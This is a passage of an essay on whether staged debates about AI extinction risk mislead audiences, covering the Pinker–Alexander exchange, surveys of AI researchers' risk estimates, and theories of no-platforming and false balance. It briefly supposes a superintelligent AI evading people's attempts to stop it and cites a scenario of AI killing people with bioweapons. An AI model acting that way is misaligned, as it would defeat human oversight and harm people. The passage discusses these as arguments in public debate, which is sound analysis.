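Price gives a reason to hear the warnings, and Swoboda and colleagues give a reason to hear the critics and question them closely. In early 2025 they observed that criticism of the extinction claim was common in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, but that scholars had hardly ever developed it rigorously. They named one exception, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They did not count publications, so this is an informed impression. They also have a stake in the dispute, because one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Longer critiques such as *AI going rogue?* and *AI as Normal Technology* have since narrowed the gap.

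Swoboda and colleagues rewrote three popular arguments as numbered premises and examined each one to show what the criticism had been missing. One argument was the distraction claim. Another holds that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings, such as recklessness or belief in hype. On this view, society has good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so it need not spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

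The weak premise is that disaster always requires human failing. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the premise doesn't help identify which failings to correct. Identifying them may require studying the scenarios that the argument was meant to set aside.

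The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Others have argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, or that somebody would notice the danger and switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues separate the chances that come before anyone builds a superintelligence from those that come after. They think the later chances are unreliable, because a system that far surpasses people at planning and persuasion could probably find ways around them. The earlier chances are real, but risk proponents already accept that. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use one of them.

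Much of this testing is easier in writing than in a live debate. LeCun's assurance that engineers would stop if they could not make AI safe is a version of the third argument, and David Krueger's good reply about who pays for safety came only after the debate, in a comment on a blog post. A live debate can add pressure, because a columnist can ignore a philosophy paper about his argument much more easily than an opponent questioning him in front of an audience.

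### The debate that Pinker declined

Scott Alexander wanted to put that kind of pressure on Pinker in September 2026. The two had disagreed about AI for years, mostly in writing. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) describes email exchanges in which Alexander and Aaronson, a computer scientist, were more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, while Pinker was more impressed by its blunders. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker dismissing discussions of the AI threat as detached from every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination" and, in the same passage, criticising the habits of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

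*An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) reproduces the challenge to debate that Alexander posted on 20 September. Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate "anywhere, anytime", though he had never debated in public.

The side whose view Pinker had called preposterous demanded the debate. That eagerness is poor evidence about whether the view deserves a debate. A critic who worries about conferring legitimacy would expect it from people outside the mainstream, as with the creationists, but someone who was right but kept being dismissed by famous people would ask for the same thing.

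Pinker refused on 26 September, calling formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever put-downs, bring out people's instinct for dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, on whether humankind's best days lie ahead, and recalled that his opponent Malcolm Gladwell had opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he still thought little of the event. He wanted any bet to be about checkable predictions, not about who swayed the crowd.

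Pinker's objections to the format would apply equally to a debate about tax policy, and none of them was that a debate would dignify Alexander or his view. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, said they agreed about almost everything, and published all this in a magazine under a title with Alexander's name in it. He would be unlikely to do that if he were trying to deny Alexander standing. He stood by his judgement that most doomsday scenarios are preposterous, but distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person.

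Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reporting that podcasters and debating societies had sent him many offers to host the event. He agreed with Pinker that live debates are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking", but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable, and wanted to read it aloud to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. Alexander's case for debating differs from Mill's because he wanted to hold a public figure to account for what he had said, and for that purpose it mattered little whether the audience learned anything about AI.

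Alexander did much of this in writing. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising to superhuman levels, because any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that each generation of OpenAI's models had been more capable than the last, and that nobody had a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He then set out Pinker's record. In 2022 the failures under discussion included GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Alexander pointed out that an OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

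The record supports Alexander on how far AI would improve. It doesn't settle whether a more capable system would have goals that conflict with human interests, or whether people could control it, and the extinction claim depends on both. A debate would have been a poor place to present this evidence, because the audience would have had to trust Alexander's selection of quotations. His readers could follow his links and check what Pinker had written.

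Pinker took nearly seven weeks to answer. His reply appeared on 23 November, and the magazine Quillette lists it as a 52-minute read. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) repeats that he declined because competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. His first section, headed with Alexander's "Really? Really?", quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that Alexander and his co-writers had called 2027 the most likely year. The passage he quotes dates the killing to mid-2030, so 2027 cannot have been their date for the extinction itself. A reader can notice this by comparing two paragraphs, but a listener would probably miss it.

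Robbins (2026) describes more of the answer in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points in the novelist's voice. Pinker calls estimates such as Alexander's "moods with decimal points", which is also an objection to Price's reply about Pascal's mugging. Pinker thinks AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is insurance against catastrophe, but Alexander expects people to hand over that control. Robbins scores the contest two and a half to one for Pinker, and complains that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" without learning what they disagree about. The score is a joke, but it shows that a written exchange can also become a contest for spectators.

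Pinker declined the debate, but four days after his long answer he made his case on Michael Shermer's podcast (in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*), in an episode that lists no opposing guest. Alexander had asked for someone to push back in person, and in letters Pinker did not have to answer each point as it came up. Letters gave both men time to check sources and as much space as they wanted, but a reader still sees one writer on each side, just as a debate audience sees two teams. The opposing comments that misled Koehler's participants were written, so moving a debate onto paper may avoid the put-downs that Pinker disliked without removing the risk of false balance.

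## Whether experts agree enough for equal time to mislead

Critics of climate coverage could show that equal time misled people because researchers had measured about 97 percent agreement among climate scientists. AI researchers' answers to comparable surveys about extinction vary much more. Whether a debate with two speakers on each side would represent expert opinion fairly depends on the exact motion and on which experts the organiser wants to represent.

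### What AI researchers answered

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In autumn 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part.

The survey asked about extinction in two questions. For one, participants had to assume that people will eventually build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Extinction was the example of an extremely bad effect. The other question asked directly for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each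 participant received one of three versions of this question at random.

| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| The same, caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

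On the first question, 38 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance, and between 41 and 51 percent did on the three direct versions. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That makes the researchers sound as if they agreed, but 5 percent was only the median of a wide range of answers. One in ten gave at least 25 percent on the first question, and about four in ten gave less than 5 percent. Many were also both hopeful and worried, so they have no obvious place in a two-sided debate. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

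The next survey in the series took place in 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. More than half of the participants put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. This may not be a real increase, because 51 percent had already done so in 2023 on the version of the question about losing control. Alexander adds that 72 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, compared with 70 percent in 2023.

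Opinion about the speed of AI development may have changed more. In 2023, 35 percent of participants said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38 percent said faster progress would, and 27 percent preferred the current speed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys were separate, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the change. People can also want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, so the newer figure doesn't measure how many researchers fear extinction.

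A team at University College London asked a different question and got a very different impression. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes how the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Participants answered in their own words, and the team concluded that existential threat was not the researchers' main concern.

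The two results are compatible. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and be certain that AI will spread false information. She could honestly tell the UCL team that false information worries her most and tell Grace's team 5 percent. A critic who cites only the UCL survey will make researchers look less worried about extinction than they are, while someone who cites only Grace's figures may give the impression that extinction is their main worry.

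### Who answered, and what they had in front of them

About 85 percent of the people Grace's team contacted did not take part. If people who fear AI were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate the profession's concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers requests for work from strangers. She suspected the survey attracted more junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard".

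Grace answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also paid participants, which gave people with no strong views a reason to answer, and about 95 percent of those who answered the first question finished the survey. A 15 percent response rate is normal for such a large survey, and the UCL team's was 4 percent. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version of the 2023 paper, that most groups had responded at similar rates. Women were one of the exceptions. They took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

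Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. Participants who had at most discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. They are unlikely to have taken part to sound an alarm, so their answers are good evidence that the median doesn't depend on a group of committed worriers. They are weaker evidence about the share of people who gave 10 percent or more, because two groups with the same median can differ in how many people gave high answers.

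Even if all the researchers who didn't respond would have answered below 10 percent, which is far more lopsided than anyone has suggested, the participants who gave 10 percent or more would still make up 6 to 8 percent of everyone contacted. That is about twice the 3 percent or so of climate scientists who are outside the consensus on what causes warming. If 30 percent of the nonrespondents would have given at least 10 percent, the share for the whole group would be just under a third. So response bias could make a two-to-one majority look like an even split, but it couldn't plausibly hide a consensus as strong as the one on climate.

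The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the median answer was 10 percent for the narrower question and 5 percent for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves. Each group had hundreds of randomly assigned people, though, so the difference suggests that mentioning loss of control made extinction seem more likely.

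The team found the same sensitivity in questions about timing. When participants named the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When other participants estimated the chance that machines would do so by particular years, their combined answers put the even chance 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but the same examples might lower their estimates too.

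Dietterich complained more specifically that some questions told participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which many researchers doubt. This is a fair criticism of the first question, but the three direct versions did not include that assumption, and more people gave at least 10 percent on them. Some participants may still have had the assumption in mind from earlier in the survey.

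Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. One version of the question named a rough mechanism, loss of control, and it got the highest estimates. A detailed scenario might have lowered them, since a careful reader could disagree with each extra step.

Critics also point to the project's funding. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has been funded by Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, some of whom had supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace replied that her colleagues hold more varied views than people assume, and that she has written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction. She says in the FAQ that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular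 donor, and that much of the money went to participants to reduce bias. The project has published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with its computer code, so outsiders can check part of the work, but not how participants would have answered if a team with other interests had chosen the questions. The UCL survey gives some indication of that, and its results were different.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

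Even a perfectly representative survey might only collect what Steven Pinker calls "moods with decimal points". A forecaster who often announces a 10 percent chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but nobody can test an estimate of human extinction that way. Dietterich doubts that most participants carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their answers.

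Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They say their participants are experts in AI with no special skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often predicted badly. The survey's forecasts also moved 13 years in about one year. In 2022 participants collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 the date was 2047. AI had advanced a great deal in between, but a forecast that changes so quickly isn't firm. The earlier date also doesn't show whether a very capable system would be hostile or hard to control, though people who fear extinction might say that the danger must be greater if such machines are coming sooner.

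Grace gives two reasons for publishing the guesses anyway. The first is that people had often said nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, but the survey shows it is false. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about how dangerous AI is, even when they decide not to regulate it. But she thinks people should treat the figures as rough estimates and respond with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

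Her first reason matters most for the dispute about debates, because a charge of false balance is often about what experts believe, and the survey can measure that fairly well while measuring the danger poorly. If 45 percent of researchers think the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent, a debate that presents this as a fringe view misinforms its audience, even if all those researchers are wrong.

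A survey of experts can't settle a complaint about the evidence itself, such as the one Melanie Mitchell made in Toronto. Rough estimates are enough for Huw Price's argument, which depends only on credible people putting the chance of extinction well above zero.

### Whose opinion the panel should reflect

Margaret Mitchell also objected that Grace's team had left out conferences on AI ethics, such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Researchers who publish there might give lower estimates of the risk of extinction, or refuse to give any. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to learn what the people who build and study AI systems think, but less sense if it is to find out how AI will affect society, because many of the people who study its effects publish at those conferences.

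In February 2026, 59 people invited to an upcoming summit for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave estimates that they allowed the organisers to publish. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent. AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in 2023 on the closest comparable question, which asked about the next 100 years.

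These people have probably thought harder about extinction than most of Grace's participants. But people who already thought the danger was large had more reason to spend their careers on it, and choosing whom to invite to a summit selects for commitment again. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which could mean that thinking about it makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more. AI researchers may be biased in the other direction, because few people like to think their work could lead to disaster.

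*Superforecasters*, who have an exceptional record of predicting events that others can check, have a skill that both groups may lack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports estimates from a panel of superforecasters, AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In spring 2026, the panel estimated when AI would outperform very good professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, assuming this happens before 2100. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. The safety leaders gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2033. The definitions differ, but they are close enough to suggest that safety leaders expect very capable AI much sooner than the others do. Forecasters who agree with AI scientists about dates could still disagree with them about extinction.

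Social scientists tend to question asking researchers for probabilities at all, since this treats them as sources of predictions. The UCL team instead wanted to know how the people who steer the technology see its risks. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the team behind a survey of AI researchers complaining that the "wide range of views among those researching AI" gets drowned out by "the loud voices of a few powerful people". Staged debates are open to the same complaint, since organisers prefer famous speakers.

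Employees of the leading AI companies know unreleased systems better than any of these groups, but the public evidence of their views comes from those who chose to share them. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the United States government to support tools for slowing AI development. *Scientists and Insiders Counter the AI Doom Warnings* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September, anonymous staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind told the BBC that the warnings about extinction were vague. The signatures show that many employees hold a view, but not what share of employees do, and a few anonymous interviews are even weaker evidence.

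No group is expert in every part of the extinction claim. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to judge how capable AI systems will become, and safety researchers have studied most closely whether people could control them. Whether governments and companies would react in time is partly a question for social scientists. An organiser who wants to claim that a panel reflects expert opinion should therefore choose a group of experts before looking at their answers, and say which group it is. For a motion about the size of the risk, the AI researchers in Grace's surveys are the most reasonable default, because there are many of them and her team did not select them for their views about extinction.

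### One panel under three motions

Suppose an organiser wants a four-person panel to reflect researchers' views. Each speaker then represents 25 percent of the profession, so the number speaking for the motion should be roughly four times the share of researchers who accept it.

The first motion is that the risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI is at least 10 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of participants accepted this in 2023, and more than half did in 2024. In a debate with four speakers, a proportional split would give the motion between one and a half and a little over two supporters. Two against two is about right, though one against three might be closer if the people who did not answer were more sceptical than those who did.

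The second motion is that AI is more likely than not to cause extinction. On the 2023 survey's first question, only about one in ten participants gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more, so at most about a tenth can have given more than 50 percent. The minority could be larger on the direct questions. On the version with the highest answers, the median was 10 percent and the middle half of the answers covered 29 percentage points, so at least three-quarters of participants answered 39 percent or less, and at most a quarter can have thought extinction more likely than not. The panel should have at most one speaker for the motion, because two would make a view held by a small minority look as common as its opposite.

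Safety leaders' estimates would not justify an equal panel on this motion. Their median was 25 percent, so at most half of them, and probably fewer, put the chance of extinction above 50 percent. Even a debate meant to reflect the opinions of people who work on preventing extinction should have at most two of its four speakers arguing that extinction is likely.

The third motion is that reducing the risk of extinction deserves priority over AI's present harms. None of these surveys had researchers choose between the two. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* does not show which its signatories would choose either. It puts extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so a signatory could still think that biased algorithms deserve just as much attention.

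The 70 percent who wanted a higher priority for safety research are weaker evidence for the motion than they appear, because some of them may have wanted more work on bias. Grace and colleagues defined safety research in two ways. Both definitions included work on existential risks, and one also included work on reducing bias in AI models. Answers did not differ significantly between the two definitions.

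The remaining evidence counts against the motion. When participants rated 11 possible problems over the next thirty years, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of worsening inequality. More than half thought that getting AI systems to do what people really want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but participants generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

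*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, panellists usually answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. The experts put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power and false information among the most important risks. This list mixes present and future harms, and most of these experts would probably discuss both if a debate organiser let them. They also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates are weak evidence about extinction.

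Two speakers for this motion would therefore probably be too many, though the surveys can't show by how much. Many researchers might also refuse to choose a side, and a panel that reflected them would include a speaker who takes neither.

| Motion | Share of AI researchers who accept it | Speakers for the motion, out of four | Is two against two fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is at least 10 percent | 38 to 51 percent in 2023, over half in 2024 | About two | Yes |
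| Extinction is more likely than not | At most 10 to 25 percent, depending on the question | One or none | No, it favours the motion |
| Extinction deserves priority over present harms | Nobody has asked directly | Probably fewer than two | Probably not |

The Toronto motion didn't specify a probability, so whether the line-up looks fair depends on how someone reads the motion. If it meant a risk of at least 10 percent, two speakers on each side was about right. If it meant any risk above zero, as Max Tegmark read it, three speakers for and one against would have been fairer, because at least 64 percent of Grace's participants gave extremely bad outcomes some chance. An audience member who thought it meant that extinction was likely would have seen too many speakers supporting it. A moderator could have prevented some of this confusion by stating the probability in dispute before the first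 vote.

### No consensus to appeal to

The surveys contradict Nathalie Maréchal's statement that there is a scientific consensus against the extinction claim, unless she would exclude most AI researchers from the relevant science, because about four in ten AI researchers give extinction at least a 10 percent chance. Risk proponents don't have a consensus on their side either. AI researchers are far from agreeing that extinction is likely, or even that the chance is at least 10 percent, whereas climate scientists do agree about the cause of warming.

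Even if 97 percent of AI researchers agreed today on the probability of human extinction from AI, they would have less evidence for it than the IPCC had for its reports on warming.

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC report is a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by an international group of experts. The experts called the technology's future "remarkably uncertain" in the first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), and wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Before a debate on extinction, a moderator could honestly read out those words as a weight-of-evidence statement, along with the survey figures for the exact motion.

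Experts agree more on what to do about the uncertainty. In both 2023 and 2024, about seven in ten participants wanted safety research to have a higher priority. On a motion calling for that, a panel with three speakers in favour and one against would be more accurate than equal teams, and risk proponents could reasonably object to a second sceptic. On a motion to slow AI development, the 2023 answers would have justified only one or two speakers in favour, and the survey reported in November 2026 would justify at least two.

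## Whether a place on the stage makes a view more credible

An organiser who matches the mix of speakers to survey results avoids false balance, but may still raise the standing of a bad argument by putting its defender on a stage. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton called this effect status conferral in their 1948 essay *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*. They wrote that newspapers and radio raise the standing of the people, policies and movements they cover. Some of this comes from endorsement, because readers may take a respected newspaper's support for a candidate as the judgement of experts. But Lazarsfeld and Merton thought that attention alone raises a person's standing, because audiences believe, circularly, that people who matter receive mass attention and that anyone who receives it must therefore matter.

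Jeřábek (2011) attributes the success of Lazarsfeld and Merton's joint work to Lazarsfeld's experience with research methods and Merton's skill in theory. Their idea of status conferral drew more on theory, since the essay reported no experiment that isolated the effect.

Levy describes a similar effect, but thinks the audience may be reasoning well. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. If they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less confident and check again. But if the sum is difficult and one of them has a doctorate in mathematics, the other should probably defer to her. Like the doctorate, an invitation from a respected host can be evidence that a speaker is credible.

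The two accounts disagree about what raises a speaker's standing. For Lazarsfeld and Merton it can be attention from any source, so a video that millions of people watch could raise it. For Levy it is selection by a host with good judgement, which uploading one's own video does not provide. The remedies also differ. A host worried about a circular belief could explain to the audience that fame proves nothing, but one worried about misleading evidence has to change what the invitation implies or not send it.

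### Replies to Levy

A commenter on Levy's essay objected that people who lose a platform often present themselves as dissidents whose opponents fear the truth. Levy accepted that this risk is real, and that a refusal can provide the same kind of higher-order evidence as an invitation. He said that whether inviting or refusing a speaker confers more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue. If a refusal can raise a speaker's standing as much as an invitation, a host can't choose between them on the basis of Levy's argument alone.

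Levy's argument gives hosts a reason to exclude a speaker when they have good reason to think she is wrong. The same commenter pointed out that many excluded speakers say the experts have misread the evidence. Levy answered that people don't have to reopen a question whenever somebody questions the answer, and gave evolution as an example. That answer is good for evolution but much weaker for AI extinction, because researchers are divided on it. A host who excluded either side on Levy's grounds would be claiming to know something that researchers have not settled.

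*Not up for debate*, an article on no-platforming in education, argues that the pursuit of truth can give reasons to exclude speakers even on unsettled issues and to include them even on settled ones. No-platforming means preventing someone from contributing to a public debate because of their views. The article counts an issue as settled when only one side has the support of empirical evidence and cogent arguments. Stronger reasons can override those that come from the pursuit of truth. Mill's argument gives one reason to include speakers on settled issues, since students who never meet a creationist may forget why they accept evolution.

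Another commenter suggested that a university might be right to lend a speaker some credibility, because people would otherwise ignore arguments they ought to consider. Levy called this position coherent. He complained that defenders of open speech usually argue instead that audiences should listen even to abhorrent views, and that they overlook the credibility an invitation adds.

Levy's examples suggest a way to invite a speaker without vouching for her. He notes that an invitation counts for much less if the audience learns that the speaker gave the university a large donation or is the dean's cousin. A moderator could likewise tell the audience that the organisers chose a speaker because she is the best-known defender of a view that few experts hold. The audience would then have little reason to treat her presence as a sign of expert support. But this would not prevent the kind of status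 conferral that comes from attention alone.

A place in a staged debate is somewhat weaker evidence that a speaker's view is credible than an invitation to lecture. A university that invites one person to lecture on the future of AI can choose anyone in the field, while a debate organiser who needs two speakers against a motion has to find two, however weak the case against it is. But Koehler's experiments suggest that people are bad at allowing for how the opinions they see were selected.

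### Exclusion by a field's own standards

No-platforming began in the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students barred student unions from giving the National Front, a fascist party, a place to speak on campus. Campaigners later applied the idea to many other speakers, and for more varied reasons. In 2018, 122 University of Chicago faculty members objected to a debate with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They argued that his speech dehumanised marginalised people and that his positions were not based on evidence or rigorous inquiry. Elford (2023), in *No Platforming and Academic Freedom*, likewise separates the objection that a speech inflicts harm from the objection that a platform gives a view credibility it doesn't deserve.

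The philosophers Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan (2018) defended excluding some speakers by pointing out that universities already discriminate between views. A geography department doesn't hire people who think the earth is flat, and journals reject papers that fall below a field's standards. Few people think this violates academic freedom, which exists partly so that experts can make such judgements without interference. Simpson and Srinivasan argue that a university may likewise turn away an outside speaker because she lacks competence by the standards of the relevant discipline. They recognise that this test is much harder to apply when the discipline itself disagrees about who is competent or which views are respectable.

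Their argument has the advantage of not depending on how audiences react. A department can refuse a flat-earther even if his lecture would convince nobody. But it applies to fewer venues than Levy's, since concert halls and podcasts, unlike universities, have no duty to uphold a discipline's standards.

Testing speakers for expertise gives critics of AI debates little help. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio helped to create modern machine learning, and Melanie Mitchell and Max Tegmark both do research on AI, so all four Toronto speakers would pass a test of competence in AI. A critic could answer that the relevant subject is the social effects of technology, or the control of systems more capable than people, and some of the four would do worse on those. Who may speak then depends on which discipline is chosen, and people on each side would choose differently. The test is more useful for keeping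 out a commentator with no expertise in any part of the subject.

### Four scientists and three decisions

In the 1980s an American television station wanted the biologist Richard Dawkins to debate a creationist. Dawkins telephoned the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould for advice, as he recounts in an essay explaining why he refuses such invitations. Gould told him not to do it, saying that creationists did not need to win and only needed the public to see one of them share a platform with a real scientist. Levy adds that a creationist might well win anyway, since winning a debate depends on presentation as much as substance.

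Gould's refusal applied only to events whose main value to creationists was his presence. He was willing to answer them where a judge or a reader could check the evidence. In 1981 he testified in a federal trial over an Arkansas law that required schools to teach creationism alongside evolution, and he often wrote about the subject.

Bill Nye, a science educator famous in the United States for a children's television programme, debated Ken Ham, head of the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis, at Ham's Creation Museum in Kentucky on 4 February 2014. They debated whether creation is a viable model of origins in the modern scientific era. Nye said he wanted to draw attention to science education, and a very large audience watched online. Many viewers thought he had won. About nine in ten respondents to a poll on the website Christian Today said so, but anyone could vote, so the result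 may not represent the audience.

Later that month, Ham announced that a bond sale had raised enough money to begin building a replica of Noah's Ark, and he credited publicity from the debate. The ark opened in 2016. This seems to support Gould's warning, since Ham benefited from a debate he seems to have lost. But Ham had an interest in making the debate sound successful, and the bond sale had begun before it took place. Nobody knows how many buyers the debate brought in. Even if it did bring in money, the buyers may have already agreed with Ham, in which case the debate gave him publicity without making creationism more credible.

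The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez faced a similar decision in June 2023, five days before the Munk Debate. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines who was then running for president, had appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Hotez had criticised the episode. Rogan offered $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he would debate Kennedy on the show, and others raised the total to more than $1 million. Hotez refused to debate Kennedy but offered to discuss vaccines with Rogan on the show.

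The refusal had the effect that Levy's commenter described. Elon Musk wrote that Hotez was afraid of a public debate because he knew he was wrong, and people confronted Hotez outside his home in Houston. Kennedy became the United States health secretary in 2025, but that doesn't show Hotez was wrong to refuse. Kennedy had a famous name and a large following before Rogan's offer, and a debate might have enlarged that following. The case does show that a refusal can fail to keep a view off the stage, since Kennedy had already talked at length to Rogan's audience with no scientist there to answer him.

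### What happens when nobody answers

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) tested the effect of such an absence in six online experiments, analysing answers from 1,773 participants. They used the same invented disease, dysomeria, as the later study of mock television discussions. The speaker argued against vaccination in five experiments and against action on climate change in the sixth. The first experiment presented the discussion as a radio show to 112 German university students. The others used written discussions and more varied samples, including two from the United States with 227 and 921 people.

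Every participant first received an interview with the science denier, the researchers' term for someone who rejects well-supported findings because they conflict with his beliefs. Schmid and Betsch then randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. In the first, nobody answered the denier. In the second, an advocate for science answered with facts about the topic, which the researchers call topic rebuttal. In the third, the advocate exposed the denier's misleading technique, and in the fourth he did both. Participants reported their attitude to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to act, before and after the discussion.

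One denier demanded that the vaccine be 100 percent safe. An advocate could respond with topic rebuttal, by describing the vaccine's excellent safety record, or with technique rebuttal, by pointing out that no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin, and that demanding complete safety is a common trick called an impossible expectation. The other four techniques on the researchers' list were fake experts, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic.

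The table gives the combined results in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | 0.32 lower | 0.21 lower |
| An advocate answered, compared with nobody answering | 0.49 higher | 0.57 higher |
| Facts about the topic, compared with no such facts | 0.21 higher | 0.33 higher |
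| Technique exposed, compared with not exposed | 0.31 higher | 0.31 higher |
| Both kinds of answer, compared with one | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Answering with facts and exposing the denier's technique both helped, and the researchers found no sign that either backfired, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines. Those groups were more vulnerable to the denier and tended to benefit more from an answer, but these comparisons were exploratory and are less certain than the main results. In the climate experiment, the denier worsened people's attitudes to climate action but did not clearly reduce their intention to act.

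This is strong evidence against refusing every invitation on principle. If a television programme will broadcast an interview with a vaccine opponent whether or not a scientist comes, a scientist who stays away leaves the audience with the most harmful of the four versions. She doesn't need to be a brilliant debater to help, since either kind of answer worked and combining them didn't reliably work better.

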